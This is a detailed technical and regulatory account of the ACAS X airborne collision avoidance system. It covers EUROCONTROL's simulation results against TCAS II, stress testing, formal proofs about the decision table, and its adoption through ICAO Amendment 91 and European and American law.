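ICAO gave governments such a comparison in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), the letter announcing that ACAS Xa would become an accepted alternative to TCAS II. It reported a reduction in NMAC probability of "about 20 per cent", with fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. ICAO attributed this to "extensive evaluations" using the same kind of simulation as the studies of version 7.1, but did not name them. ICAO had used the same sentence in its 2020 proposal, so the figure cannot come from EUROCONTROL's 2022 report. It most likely comes from the FAA's validation work for the equipment standards, which produced reports in August 2018 and January 2020.

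EUROCONTROL's results agree with the figure for European traffic as a whole, but they vary widely between kinds of encounter:

| Encounters | TCAS II version 7.1 | ACAS Xa | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, crews obey, intruders without ADS-B | 4.9% | 4.2% | About −16% |
| All, crews obey, intruders with ADS-B | 4.9% | 3.7% | About −24% |
| Both aircraft equipped, both crews obey | Below 0.2% | Below 0.2% | No significant difference |
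| Both aircraft equipped, one crew ignores its RAs | 3.9% | 2.1% | About −47% |

(The changes do not exactly match the ratios, which are rounded.)

The simulated traffic produced 3,835 NMACs without any collision avoidance system, about 188 with TCAS II, and between 142 and 161 with ACAS Xa. Only about 4 of the remaining NMACs involved two equipped aircraft. As long as crews follow the advisories, almost all of ACAS Xa's improvement over TCAS II therefore comes from encounters with aircraft that have no collision avoidance system. For this reason, EUROCONTROL recommended studying whether to encourage smaller aircraft to broadcast ADS-B.

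EUROCONTROL also estimated that Europe would have a mid-air collision about every 3 years without TCAS II, and has one about every 10 years with it. If collisions fall in proportion to NMACs, a 20% reduction would prevent about one European collision every 50 years, a benefit too small for any airline or authority to confirm by counting accidents.

### What Europe tested

The European study used 9 million artificial encounters to measure the safety of Change Proposal 1, a revision of the original 2018 standard. Simulating them with various combinations of equipment and pilot behaviour required about 140 million runs, which took three months on cloud computers. EUROCONTROL concentrated on finding measures on which ACAS Xa was significantly worse than TCAS II.

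EUROCONTROL took its criteria from SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management. The SESAR Joint Undertaking distinguishes encounter models that generate near-collisions, used to measure safety, from those that include aircraft passing further apart, used to measure how often the system disturbs pilots and controllers. To measure these disturbances, EUROCONTROL also used the radar recordings directly.

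The clearest benefit was fewer alerts. In simulations of the recorded encounters, ACAS Xa issued 638 RAs, about 60% fewer than TCAS II's 1,624. When one aircraft was levelling off 1,000 feet above or below another in level flight, the main source of unwanted RAs in Europe, the reduction was 86%.

### Where ACAS Xa did worse

ACAS Xa was less safe than TCAS II between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft were equipped and both crews followed their advisories. The risk ratio was 0.36% with TCAS II. With ACAS Xa, it was 0.40% for intruders with ADS-B and 0.46% for those without. EUROCONTROL ran 6.6 million of its 9 million encounters on this combination. It traced the problem to vertical chases, the geometry of the Überlingen collision. ACAS Xa sometimes told one aircraft to level off when this would take the two aircraft through the same altitude.

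EUROCONTROL considered the increase acceptable because ACAS Xa performs much better when one crew ignores its RAs. The increase is at most 0.1 percentage points, compared with an improvement of 1.8 points when one crew does not respond, so ACAS Xa is safer overall if more than 1 crew in 18 fails to respond. Operational studies suggest that the real proportion is higher. The argument is sound, but crews who follow their RAs in this altitude band face slightly more risk, while the benefit comes in encounters where a crew does not follow them.

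In the radar data, ACAS Xa also issued no RA requiring a change of flight path in 13 of the 86 very close encounters, compared with 2 for TCAS II. In all 13, the aircraft converged very slowly, and the safety simulations showed no substantial increase in collision risk. SESAR had set a minimum of 95% for the share of very close encounters with such an RA and listed it among the criteria "to be absolutely satisfied", but ACAS Xa reached 85%. Working groups at RTCA and EUROCAE accepted the lower rate in exchange for fewer alerts. EUROCONTROL treated the criteria as guidance because they dated from 2015 and were meant to guide the design.

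In European traffic, ACAS Xa reduced reversals in some types of encounter but increased them in others. When both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, ACAS Xa produced 82% fewer reversals than TCAS II in the artificial encounters. Against unequipped intruders, reversals increased by 37% in the artificial encounters and more than doubled in the recorded ones. EUROCONTROL concluded that ACAS Xa might increase the overall rate of reversals. Pilots may also have less time to prepare. Against unequipped intruders in the recorded encounters, ACAS Xa issued 104 RAs without a TA at least 5 seconds earlier, compared with 71 for TCAS II.

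The artificial and recorded encounters gave opposite results for RAs that took an aircraft more than 300 feet from its original path. Against unequipped intruders, these RAs were 39% more frequent with ACAS Xa in the recordings but 31% less frequent in the artificial encounters. EUROCONTROL trusted the recordings because a model can introduce distortions. Analysts can compare the two sources for alerts, since there are hundreds of them, but not for NMACs, so the risk ratios depend on the model in a way that nobody can test directly.

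EUROCONTROL recommended that Europe accept ACAS Xa, monitor it closely in service and teach pilots that some very close encounters will not produce an RA.

### Simulated pilots and real ones

Most of these results assume either that every crew responds as ICAO's standard pilot does or that one crew does not respond. Real crews may respond late, too weakly or in the wrong direction. Simulations that vary the pilots' reactions and the sensor errors often give higher NMAC probabilities than the conventional method, and the increase is consistently larger for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II. Some of ACAS Xa's 20% advantage may therefore depend on standard pilot responses and accurate sensors, although its lead over TCAS II when one crew ignores its RAs is evidence against this.

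EUROCONTROL's accident estimate also suggests that simulations overstate the safety benefit of both systems. One collision every 10 years instead of every 3 corresponds to a ratio of about 30%, far above the 4.9% for TCAS II when crews follow their RAs. The estimate is rough, and collisions are not the same as NMACs, but non-compliance probably accounts for much of the gap. EUROCONTROL concluded that better compliance would improve safety more than better logic would. Fewer false alarms might improve compliance, but the simulations do not include this effect.

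### Searching for failures

An encounter model can only reproduce the kinds of encounter in its data. The older European model, for example, did not adequately represent encounters like the one at Überlingen. Traffic also changes over time. Controllers at Maastricht reported that flights above 39,000 feet, once exceptional, had become common, and that the number of navigation points in their system had grown from about 2,000 to nearly 9,000 in ten years.

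Stress tests partly make up for this by focusing on difficult situations, however rare. EUROCONTROL built a model that generates only vertical chases, and the FAA used it to test ACAS Xa. When one aircraft did not respond, ACAS Xa was more than three times as safe as TCAS II version 7.1. It also did better on encounters from the FAA's Fast Time Encounter Generator, another stress-testing model. Encounters with several intruders account for less than 1% of RAs, too few for a reliable European model, so EUROCONTROL relied on American simulations of them.

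In these tests, people still decide in advance what a difficult situation looks like. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed a method in 2015, adaptive stress testing, that lets a program search for one. The program controls the random events in a simulation, such as the pilots' manoeuvres, and looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in an NMAC:

maximize Σ log p(xₜ), provided that an NMAC occurs

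Here p(xₜ) is the probability of the random events in second t. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a sequence that depends on a very unlikely coincidence gets a low score. The sequences are found by Monte Carlo tree search, a technique also used in game-playing programs, which tries many sequences and spends more time on the more promising ones. It requires no knowledge of how the collision avoidance system works internally.

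When applied to a prototype of ACAS X, the method found more NMACs than ordinary random simulation did, and the ones it found were more probable. In several of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the seconds before the pilots began to respond. A later extension runs two systems side by side and searches for encounters in which only one fails, which helps engineers check whether a new version performs worse than the old one in some situations. These searches give engineers specific failures to study, but they do not estimate how often failures occur, and a search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist.

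### Flight tests

The FAA flew a first prototype of ACAS X in 2013. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, prototype testing up to mid-2014 had focused on avoiding nuisance alerts and demonstrating a significantly better risk ratio than TCAS II version 7.1. In late 2014 NASA flew an early version of ACAS Xu on Ikhana, its Predator B research drone, in encounters with other aircraft.

Flight tests alone cannot demonstrate a better risk ratio. If test crews staged 100 encounters that would each be an NMAC without a collision avoidance system, TCAS II would fail in about 5 at the European risk ratio of 4.9%, and a system with 20% less risk would fail in about 4. Each system would need about 5,400 flights for an 80% chance of detecting this difference with 95% confidence. Katz and colleagues also note that many situations are too difficult, expensive or unsafe to reproduce in the air.

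Flight tests are better suited to checking what simulations leave out or simplify, such as antennas, radio interference and the tracker's handling of real signals. EUROCONTROL simulated the choice of RAs over the equivalent of billions of flight hours, but the evidence for surveillance and tracking covers only tens of thousands of hours, often from flight trials. EUROCONTROL warned that tracking faults missed during development could therefore appear in service. Two recent faults in TCAS II equipment had appeared in this way despite careful validation, and manufacturers took more than a year to find and correct them. The amendment that admitted ACAS Xa also includes a fix for a TCAS II surveillance problem that sometimes caused false RAs when the equipment switched from passive listening to interrogating other aircraft.

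## Mathematical proofs about the decision table

A proof can cover every encounter that fits its assumptions, while a simulation tests only a limited number. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory set out to prove when the advice in the ACAS X table is safe. The FAA funded the work as part of the system's development. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) presented the method and a first check of the table.

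No proof could show that ACAS X prevents every NMAC, because no advisory works if two aircraft at the same altitude are already too close. The table is also too large for a direct proof, which would have to cover at least half a trillion cases. The team instead used the motion of the aircraft to work out when each advisory is certain to succeed, proved the result, and compared it with the advice in the table. Their proof does not depend on the probabilities and costs behind the table, so it can also be used to check later versions.

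### One model for flight and advisories

A hybrid system is a mathematical model that combines continuous changes, such as those in an aircraft's height and speed, with instantaneous ones, such as a change of advisory. In the ACAS X model, the collision avoidance system keeps its current advisory or chooses a new one, the pilot picks an acceleration that complies with it, and the aircraft then move according to differential equations. This cycle can repeat any number of times, with different choices each time.

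The team wrote the model in a language called differential dynamic logic, in which the main statement has the form

p → [α] q

It means that if p is true at the start, q is true after every possible run of α. Here p means that the first advisory is safe, α is the cycle of advisory, pilot response and flight, and q means that no NMAC occurs. The team checked the proof with the theorem prover KeYmaera, and later work used its successor, KeYmaera X. Both accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. People still had to find the condition p and simplify much of the arithmetic by hand.

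### The safe region of an advisory

Each advisory sets a minimum or maximum vertical speed. For example, "climb" requires at least 1,500 feet per minute, and "do not climb" allows at most zero. The safe region of an advisory is a set of situations in which complying with it in any permitted way prevents an NMAC, even without a later advisory.

Suppose the system advises a climb. The ownship has vertical speed v, the advisory requires at least u, and the pilot accelerates towards u at a or more. (The design assumes a quarter of a g, about 8 feet per second squared.) The least height the ownship can have gained after t seconds is

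z(t) = vt + at²/2, until it reaches the required speed at t = (u − v)/a

z(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a), from then on

The intruder flies in a straight line, and both vertical speeds are relative to it. Let r be the horizontal distance at the start, c the closing speed and h the intruder's height above the ownship. In a head-on encounter, the climb is safe if at every moment t

|r − ct| > 500 feet or z(t) − h > 100 feet

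Whenever the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, the ownship must be more than 100 feet above the intruder. A pilot who pulls up harder or climbs faster will be above the path z(t), so checking that path covers the infinitely many ways of complying. The same reasoning applies to a descent, with the directions reversed.

In the encounter from the first section, two aircraft fly level towards each other at a combined 480 knots (810 feet per second), with the intruder 200 feet higher. A climb takes the ownship through the intruder's altitude, so it must gain 300 feet before the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet. The ownship reaches the required climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) after 3.1 seconds. From then on, its total gain t seconds into the climb is 25t − 39 feet, which reaches 300 feet at 13.6 seconds. In that time the aircraft close by about 11,000 feet.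 The climb is therefore safe only if the aircraft are more than about 11,500 feet (1.9 nautical miles) apart when it begins.

That distance assumes the pilot responds immediately. If the pilot may take 3 seconds to respond, and may meanwhile accelerate the wrong way at up to a third of a g, the required distance rises to 3.4 nautical miles. A "Do not climb" advisory, by contrast, is safe at any distance if the pilot responds immediately, because the aircraft stay 200 feet apart. That is less than the separation TCAS II is designed to provide, but the proof only rules out an NMAC.

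Encounters that are not head-on reduce to the same problem. The intruder moves in a straight line relative to the ownship, and that line may cross the 500-foot circle off-centre. If the line passes n feet from the centre, the team replaces 500 in the condition with √(500² − n²). If n is more than 500, no NMAC can occur.

The proof shows that an aircraft in the safe region stays in it as long as the pilot complies. It holds for any values of the acceleration, speeds and box size, so changing these numbers does not require a new proof. But the region is defined by a condition that must hold at every moment t, which is impractical to test for billions of situations. The team therefore worked out the edge of the region by hand, as a series of parabolas and straight lines, and proved that the formulas for this edge are equivalent to the original condition.

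### Checking the real table

The first check covered 4,461,600 head-on situations in run 12, the version of the table from July 2014. In 44,306 of them, about 1%, the table's advisory was outside its safe region. No advisory met the condition in 11,524 of these, but a different advisory did in the other 32,782, which the team calls counterexamples.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, then checked all 648,591,384,375 states stored in run 13. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, 15.2 billion of them (2.3%) were counterexamples. The remaining 97.7% include states in which no advisory passes the test, so 97.7% is not the share of safe advice. A later check of only the 196 billion states with no advisory yet in force also found about 15 billion counterexamples, or nearly 8%.

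Each stored state counts equally in both percentages, however rarely it occurs, so neither percentage is the probability of bad advice in flight. In one counterexample, the ownship is climbing at 10,000 feet per minute and closing on the intruder at about 1,400 knots.

Others are more ordinary. In one, the ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher is descending at the same rate, with the two closing at 180 feet per second. With no advisory, the ownship would cross the intruder's altitude early and pass about 1,000 feet above it. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". If the crew level off at once, the ownship climbs only another 155 feet while the intruder descends 1,111, and the aircraft pass 67 feet apart vertically after 22 seconds.

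Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to the table's inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and the developers began improving those estimates as a result. The developers had already found a similar "do not climb" case in their own simulations, which suggests that the defects found through the proof were real. They also received the counterexamples to use in stress tests.

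### Advisories that can still be corrected

The developers objected that the test was too strict. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory or none, and in the example above it has 22 seconds to change its advice. The team ran many of the counterexamples through the full system, which resolved many of them with later advisories.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore defined a weaker condition. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. To test a climb, they calculate the lowest and highest paths that a complying pilot could fly until a second advisory takes effect. They then test the strongest available climb from the end of the lowest path and the strongest descent from the end of the highest path. The original advisory is safeable if either combination avoids an NMAC throughout.

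They repeated the check of run 13 with 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, which took ten computers about eight days. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, or at most 0.14% of the states. In another 11 to 14 billion states, no advisory passed even this weaker test.

The remaining counterexamples are more serious, because a second advisory may come too late. In one, both aircraft are descending, the ownship at 2,000 feet per minute and the intruder, 300 feet above it, at 3,000. They are 1,500 feet apart and closing at only 90 feet per second, so they will be within 500 feet of each other horizontally for 7 seconds, starting 12.6 seconds from now. The table tells the crew to maintain their descent. Suppose they hold the same rate for 7 seconds and then follow a second advisory:

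| Advice | Vertical gap when smallest during those 7 seconds |
|---|---|
| Maintain descent, then descend at 2,500 feet per minute | About 75 feet |
| Maintain descent, then climb | About 78 feet |
| Climb from the start, with a 5-second response | About 140 feet |

Both corrections end in an NMAC, while an immediate instruction to climb would have avoided it.

In 2015 the team and the developers were discussing how to build the safe regions into ACAS X itself. The optimization could penalize unsafe advisories heavily enough to rule them out, or the software could add such a penalty in flight, as it does near the ground. Alternatively, a separate program could check each advisory before the crew hears it and replace an unsafe one. *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, a later paper by Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, describes a controller that selects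 from sequences of actions while keeping them safe under its model.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the pilot complies within a set delay and with at least a set acceleration, so they do not cover a crew that ignores its RA or does the opposite. Assuming a longer delay can lower the number of counterexamples even though the advice is no safer. With almost no stray acceleration before the pilot responds, the number of safeable counterexamples fell from 266 million for an immediate response to 32 million for a 5-second delay. It fell because there were more states in which no advisory could help, and such states do not count as counterexamples.

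The model also assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. A predicted gap of 101 feet passes the test, although an ordinary altimeter error could turn it into an NMAC. The check leaves out encounters with several intruders and the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight for coordination and nearness to the ground.

The comparison tests every stored state, but it does not prove that the table's advice is safe between them. In flight, the software interpolates the costs, and an advisory can be best in the middle of a grid cell without being best at any of the corners. The conditions are also stricter than necessary in places, so some counterexamples would not lead to an NMAC even within the model.

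The most restrictive assumption is that the intruder never turns or changes its vertical speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, removed part of it by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder may make the worst possible moves. They proved that the ownship can always avoid an NMAC after a safe advisory if its greatest vertical acceleration is at least

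a + m

where a is the acceleration the advisory assumes and m is the most the intruder can manage. If both are a quarter of a g, the ownship needs half a g. The winning strategy is to accelerate at a + m until the ownship is moving away from the intruder fast enough, and then keep accelerating at m in case the intruder follows.

The earlier proofs covered every way of complying with an advisory, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues show only that some response works. That response may be a manoeuvre twice as hard as pilots normally make for an RA, and the advisory does not tell them to make it. Cleaveland and colleagues also proved a version in which the intruder changes its horizontal closing speed, but did not extend it to safeable advisories.

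In *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues developed a proved test for whole sequences of vertical manoeuvres and used it to evaluate run 15, the final version. Their method allows the intruder to accelerate, but the sequence of the intruder's manoeuvres must be known in advance.

### Counterexamples and averages

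A valid counterexample is consistent with the finding that ACAS Xa reduces the average risk in simulation. For example, if TCAS II leaves 100 NMACs in a large set of encounters, and a new system prevents 30 of them but causes 10 others, the new system leaves 80. That is a 20% improvement, even though the new system's advice led to an NMAC in each of the 10 new cases. EUROCONTROL found the same pattern in its simulations, where ACAS Xa was safer overall but worse in some vertical chases.

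Some counterexamples follow directly from how the optimization works. For example, without an alert, a state might lead to an NMAC only if the pilot manoeuvres sharply towards the intruder in the next few seconds, which has a probability of 0.5%. With the values in the 2011 report, an alert adds a penalty of 0.01 and can reduce the expected penalty of an NMAC by at most 0.005, so the table gives no advisory. The proof ignores probability, so the state is a counterexample if a safe advisory exists. The developers accepted some counterexamples for this reason. The proof also ignores how narrowly an advisory fails. In one counterexample, the aircraft end up 99.84 feet apart vertically, just inside the 100-foot limit.

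Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, calculated probabilities without random sampling. They used probabilistic model checking, which works through all the possible paths in a model and adds up their probabilities. Their model was a Markov decision process similar to the one behind the table, so their results depend on many of the same assumptions, such as random accelerations and a grid of states. Jeannin and colleagues avoid those assumptions, but their method cannot show how often a counterexample would occur in real traffic.

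## How ACAS X was admitted to ICAO Annex 10

Before airlines could replace TCAS II with ACAS Xa, ICAO had to change Annex 10, which described TCAS II version 7.1 as the system that met the whole of its chapter on collision avoidance. ICAO did so through Amendment 91, which became applicable on 3 November 2022. The amendment makes ACAS Xa, with or without the Xo functions, an accepted but optional alternative to version 7.1.

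### The equipment standard

RTCA and EUROCAE finished the MOPS for ACAS Xa and Xo before ICAO began its review, and published them in 2018 and 2019 as DO-385 and ED-256. The MOPS describe the algorithms step by step, in enough detail for a programmer to reproduce them, and include the numerical tables as data. They also contain test cases with the results that correctly built equipment must produce.

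A manufacturer therefore cannot compute its own table or change the penalty for a reversal. It designs the hardware, including the radio and antennas, writes the software that runs on it, and connects the unit to the aircraft's other systems. Units from two manufacturers should give the same advice when they have the same information about an intruder, but a weaker antenna or a signal-processing fault can leave one unit with different information.

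### From proposal to international standard

ICAO's Surveillance Panel, a group of experts from member states and international organisations, drafted the amendment at its third meeting. The amendment then went to the Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's technical review body, and then to the Council, which governs ICAO between assemblies.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 March 2020 | The Commission reviews the proposal and approves it for consultation |
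| 8 April 2020 | ICAO sends it to governments and organisations, with comments due by 8 October |
| 25 February 2021 | The Commission carries out its final review |
| 7 March 2022 | The Council adopts the amendment |
| 18 July 2022 | The amendment takes effect, except for any part that a majority of states has rejected |
| 3 November 2022 | The amendment becomes applicable, so states should be following it |

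Fifty-one states and six international organisations replied to ICAO's consultation. Most of the comments broadly supported the proposal, and the Commission made some changes in response. The procedure took 32 months and ended on the date ICAO had suggested at the start.

### How silence counts

After the Council adopted the amendment, each government had until 18 July 2022 to register disapproval of all or part of it. ICAO told governments that it would treat a missing reply as no disapproval, and that those who approved did not need to return the form. Stopping any part of the text would have taken objections from a majority of ICAO's 193 member states, or at least 97. Objections from all 51 states that commented in 2020 would not have been enough.

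This procedure, from Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, suits technical rules that most governments have no reason to oppose. If each state had to ratify every change, aircraft would fly under different rules for years. But the lack of objections is weak evidence that governments examined the proposal. Nearly three-quarters of ICAO's members sent no comments in the consultation, which could equally mean agreement or lack of interest.

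A government that did not object could still decline to follow the new text. Article 38 of the Convention requires a state to notify ICAO of any difference between its own rules and an international standard. The deadline for Amendment 91 was 3 October 2022. The difference may be a stricter national rule, another way of reaching the same result, or a weaker or missing rule. ICAO says its standards have "conditional binding force", meaning they bind a state except where it has notified a difference. ICAO acknowledges that these notices are not always prompt or up to date, so the lack of one does not prove that a state complies.

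### What the amendment changes

The amendment's main change is to classify ACAS X as an ACAS II, alongside TCAS II version 7.1. ACAS II is ICAO's term for a system that gives traffic advisories and vertical RAs. Annex 6 sets out which aircraft must carry an ACAS II, so ICAO could leave that annex unchanged once ACAS X counted as one. In its 2020 proposal, ICAO justified this by saying that ACAS X works with the same hardware as TCAS II and displays its advisories in the same way. But ACAS X needs more data, and the amendment requires it to receive the ownship's heading, its satellite-derived position and velocity, and the ADS-B messages of other aircraft.

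Where the two systems work differently, the annex now has parallel clauses, which begin "For TCAS Version 7.1 compliant systems" or "For ACAS X compliant systems". These are some of the differences:

| Subject | TCAS II version 7.1 | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the TA | Nominally no more than 20 seconds before the RA | Early enough for the crew to take the prescribed actions and prepare for a possible RA |
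| Sensitivity levels | Seven, of which levels 3 to 7 set RA warning times of 15 to 35 seconds | Three, for standby, TAs only, and TAs with RAs |
| Sensitivity commands from ground radar | Acts on them | Receives them but ignores the level |
| End of an RA | When the intruder passes a less strict test than the one for detecting threats, twice in a row | When the intruder is no longer a threat |

The ACAS X clause on TAs requires enough time for the crew to prepare, but sets no minimum in seconds. The 20-second figure for TCAS II is a maximum, so it limits how early a TA can come but does not guarantee any preparation time. EUROCONTROL found that ACAS Xa sometimes issues an RA with little or no warning from a TA, and the new wording gives authorities no figure for judging whether this happens too often. ICAO kept 20 seconds as the nominal maximum for ACAS X, but only in a note, and notes in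 ICAO annexes are not binding.

ICAO dropped most of the sensitivity levels because ACAS X uses its decision table instead of fixed time limits. ACAS X keeps the three lowest as labels for its operating modes. Some ground radars can send a command that changes the sensitivity level of a TCAS II unit or restricts it to TAs. ACAS X acknowledges the command, so the radars need no changes, but ACAS X does not change its behaviour in response.

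The clause on ending an RA leaves even more to the MOPS. The annex defines a threat as an intruder close enough to justify an RA, so the clause requires ACAS X to maintain an RA for as long as one is justified. The amendment refers readers to DO-385 and ED-256 for how the system decides this.

The annex sets some firm limits. ACAS X may use an ADS-B position to generate an RA only if it has checked the position by interrogating the aircraft. If the check fails, it must rely on its own measurements. This protects crews from RAs based on a faulty broadcast. Neither ACAS X nor TCAS II may reverse an RA for inadequate predicted separation more than once per intruder. The design of ACAS Xa similarly assigns an infinite cost to a second reversal. The amendment also allows for the special modes of ACAS Xo, such as one that suppresses all alerts about an aircraft the crew has designated.

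Much of the remaining text specifies radio messages. When a system issues an RA, the transponder can report it to the ground, and some countries collect these reports to monitor how often RAs occur. The RA takes up 14 bits in a TCAS II report but only 10 in an ACAS X report, where the next four bits show whether the aircraft is too low for some RAs and which kind of system sent the report. Older monitoring software would read those four bits as part of the RA. Countries that monitor RAs therefore have to update their software, and ICAO also tells them to train their incident investigators on ACAS X.

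Two aircraft with ACAS X may run different versions of the logic. The 2020 draft required every unit to transmit its hardware and software part numbers, which a ground station can use to tell the versions apart. The adopted text requires this only if the unit and its transponder have the necessary capacity.

### Claims and corrections

Section 4.4 of the annex sets the performance that ACAS II logic must achieve, including the reduction in collision risk, the rate of nuisance alerts and how far RAs take aircraft from their paths. ICAO based these requirements on what TCAS II version 7.1 achieves. The 2020 draft added a note that ACAS X performs better than TCAS II version 7.1 "in all categories listed in Section 4.4". The drafters said that evaluations had demonstrated this.

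The adopted note states only that the performance of ACAS X "is improved" and refers readers to ICAO's manual on collision avoidance. ICAO's letter does not explain the change, but the original claim of improvement in every category would have been hard to defend. EUROCONTROL's validation report, published in the same year, found ACAS Xa worse than TCAS II on several measures, including safety in some vertical chases. EUROCONTROL tested a revised version of ACAS Xa in European traffic, so its results do not directly contradict evaluations of the original version. They do show that how ACAS Xa compares with TCAS II depends on the version and the traffic.

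ICAO did not raise the requirements in section 4.4 to the level of performance it attributes to ACAS X, so a system that performed only as well as TCAS II would still meet them. This keeps version 7.1 legal, as ICAO intended, but it also means that the annex does not require ACAS X to deliver the improvement for which it was admitted.

While preparing the amendment, the drafters reviewed the whole chapter and found errors in the existing requirements. The most striking concerned false tracks, which occur when the system believes it is following an aircraft that is not there. ICAO limits the probability that an established track is false:

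| Intruder's transponder | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mode A/C, an older type without an individual address | 1% | 1.2% |
| Mode S, a newer type with an individual address | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

For Mode S, the permitted probability of a false track rose from one in a million to one in a thousand. The drafters said the old figures were wrong for existing systems, so ICAO changed the standard to fit the equipment. A false track leads to an RA only if it also appears to be on a collision course, so the new limit does not mean that one RA in a thousand is false. The old limit was wrong even though it was a binding requirement "in any traffic environment", so a precise number in an international standard does not prove that anyone has checked it against the equipment in service.

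The annex had defined a track as a sequence of at least three measurements, but ACAS X can establish a track from only two, so the drafters removed the number from the definition. They also removed the 8-second interval at which an aircraft broadcasts its RA, because ACAS X broadcasts every second and the published documents for TCAS II gave two different values. Both intervals now appear in a note.

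In the impact assessment accompanying the adopted text, ICAO predicts fewer near mid-air collisions and fewer unnecessary alerts, and as a result fewer abandoned landings, less fuel use and less noise, but does not quantify any of these benefits. It expects the cost to states to be "minimal" because the amendment only adds an option, and identifies updating monitoring software as the main expense. Elsewhere in the letter, ICAO notes that an airline installing the new system would have to update its training material, but it does not estimate the cost of the equipment or training.

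The assessment lists the security impact as "None". This is debatable, because ACAS X uses ADS-B more than TCAS II does, and ADS-B messages carry no proof of who sent them. The requirement to check positions by interrogation is a reasonable safeguard, but the assessment could have explained why it was sufficient.

### European and American law

An ICAO standard does not by itself change national law. European law accepted only version 7.1 of the logic, so even after Amendment 91, an aircraft with ACAS X could not enter the airspace of the single European sky, the EU's common system of air traffic management. The restriction also applied to foreign airlines. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023) set out the changes needed to lift this restriction.

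EASA proposed to act at three levels:

- A European Technical Standard Order, ETSO-C219a, would specify what the ACAS X unit itself must do.
- New certification specifications would cover its installation in an aircraft, including the antennas, the cockpit displays, the connection to the autopilot and the consequences of a failure.
- An amended EU regulation would allow aircraft with ACAS Xa into European airspace.

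EASA intended to issue the first two without waiting for the regulation. Manufacturers could then certify ACAS X for aircraft that fly elsewhere.

The regulation came almost two years after the proposal. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* entered into force on 10 March 2025, more than 28 months after Amendment 91 became applicable. ICAO had estimated that many states would need one to two years, and that those with a monitoring programme might take longer. For over two years, therefore, airlines flying in one of the world's busiest regions could not use a system there that ICAO had accepted.

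The regulation keeps ACAS Xa optional. An airline that already has version 7.1 does not need to do anything, and operators who install an ACAS II voluntarily have the same choice between the two systems. (Proposals to require ACAS X came later, after the Washington collision of 2025.)

Unlike ICAO's amendment, Europe's law does not mention ACAS Xo, because Europe had considered only the validation of ACAS Xa for use in its airspace. EASA's proposed equipment order covers both systems, and its guidance for crews also takes account of Xo, which European airlines may be able to use elsewhere.

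EASA had wanted the regulation to refer only to "ACAS II", with the acceptable systems listed in supporting material that the agency can change itself. The Commission instead named both systems in the regulation. This makes the law clearer, but the next collision avoidance system will need another regulation, as ACAS Xa did. Similarly, the related European rule that incorporates Annex 10 will not include ICAO amendments after No 91 until the Commission updates the amendment number in the rule.

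EASA waited for Revision A of ED-256 instead of basing its equipment order on the first edition. Revision A includes Change Proposal 1, the version that EUROCONTROL had tested. The ICAO amendment refers to DO-385 and ED-256 without a revision letter. For TCAS II, the revision letter affects compliance, since equipment built to DO-185B complies with the annex but equipment built to DO-185A does not. The amendment does not specify whether later revisions of the ACAS X standard qualify automatically. In practice, the regulators approving the equipment decide which edition applies.

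In the United States, the FAA approves ACAS X equipment through Technical Standard Order C219. EASA worked with the FAA on its own proposal and chose the name C219a to match the planned revision of the American order. Manufacturers can therefore expect similar requirements in Europe and the United States. The United States did not need to rewrite its carriage rule for airlines, section 121.356 of the federal aviation regulations, because that rule already accepts a collision avoidance system equivalent to TCAS II version 7.0 or later. Europe's more specific wording created a legal obstacle that took more than two years to remove.

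### ACAS Xu remains outside

Amendment 91 does not cover ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu can advise turns, so it belongs to a different class, ACAS III, which is for systems that give both vertical and horizontal RAs. The 2022 text only reserves places for such systems in its message formats.

In September 2023 the Surveillance Panel endorsed changes that would have admitted ACAS Xu to Annex 10. ICAO's *Proposal for Amendment (PFA) to Annex 10, Volume IV* (2024) contains detailed provisions for ACAS III, places ACAS Xu in that class and refers to its equipment standards, DO-386 and ED-275. It would also change the definition of a collision avoidance system. The existing definition covers systems that advise a pilot about aircraft with transponders. The new one would also include systems that send their instructions to an automatic flight control system, and systems that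 detect other aircraft by radar.

The panel classified ACAS Xu as an ACAS III because the ACAS III requirements were based on the functions of ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu is therefore certain to meet them, so its compliance would not be independent evidence that it is safe. The requirements could still be useful for judging a later competitor.

The next amendment, Amendment 92, apparently left these provisions out. ICAO adopted it on 25 March 2026, and it became applicable on 26 November 2026. It came from the same panel meeting, but CAAF's *Adoption of Amendment 92 to Annex 10, Vol IV* (2026), a summary by Fiji's civil aviation authority, lists changes to transponders, ground radar and ADS-B but none to the requirements for collision avoidance logic. The changes include a new transponder code, 7400, which alerts controllers that a remotely piloted aircraft has lost the link to its pilot.

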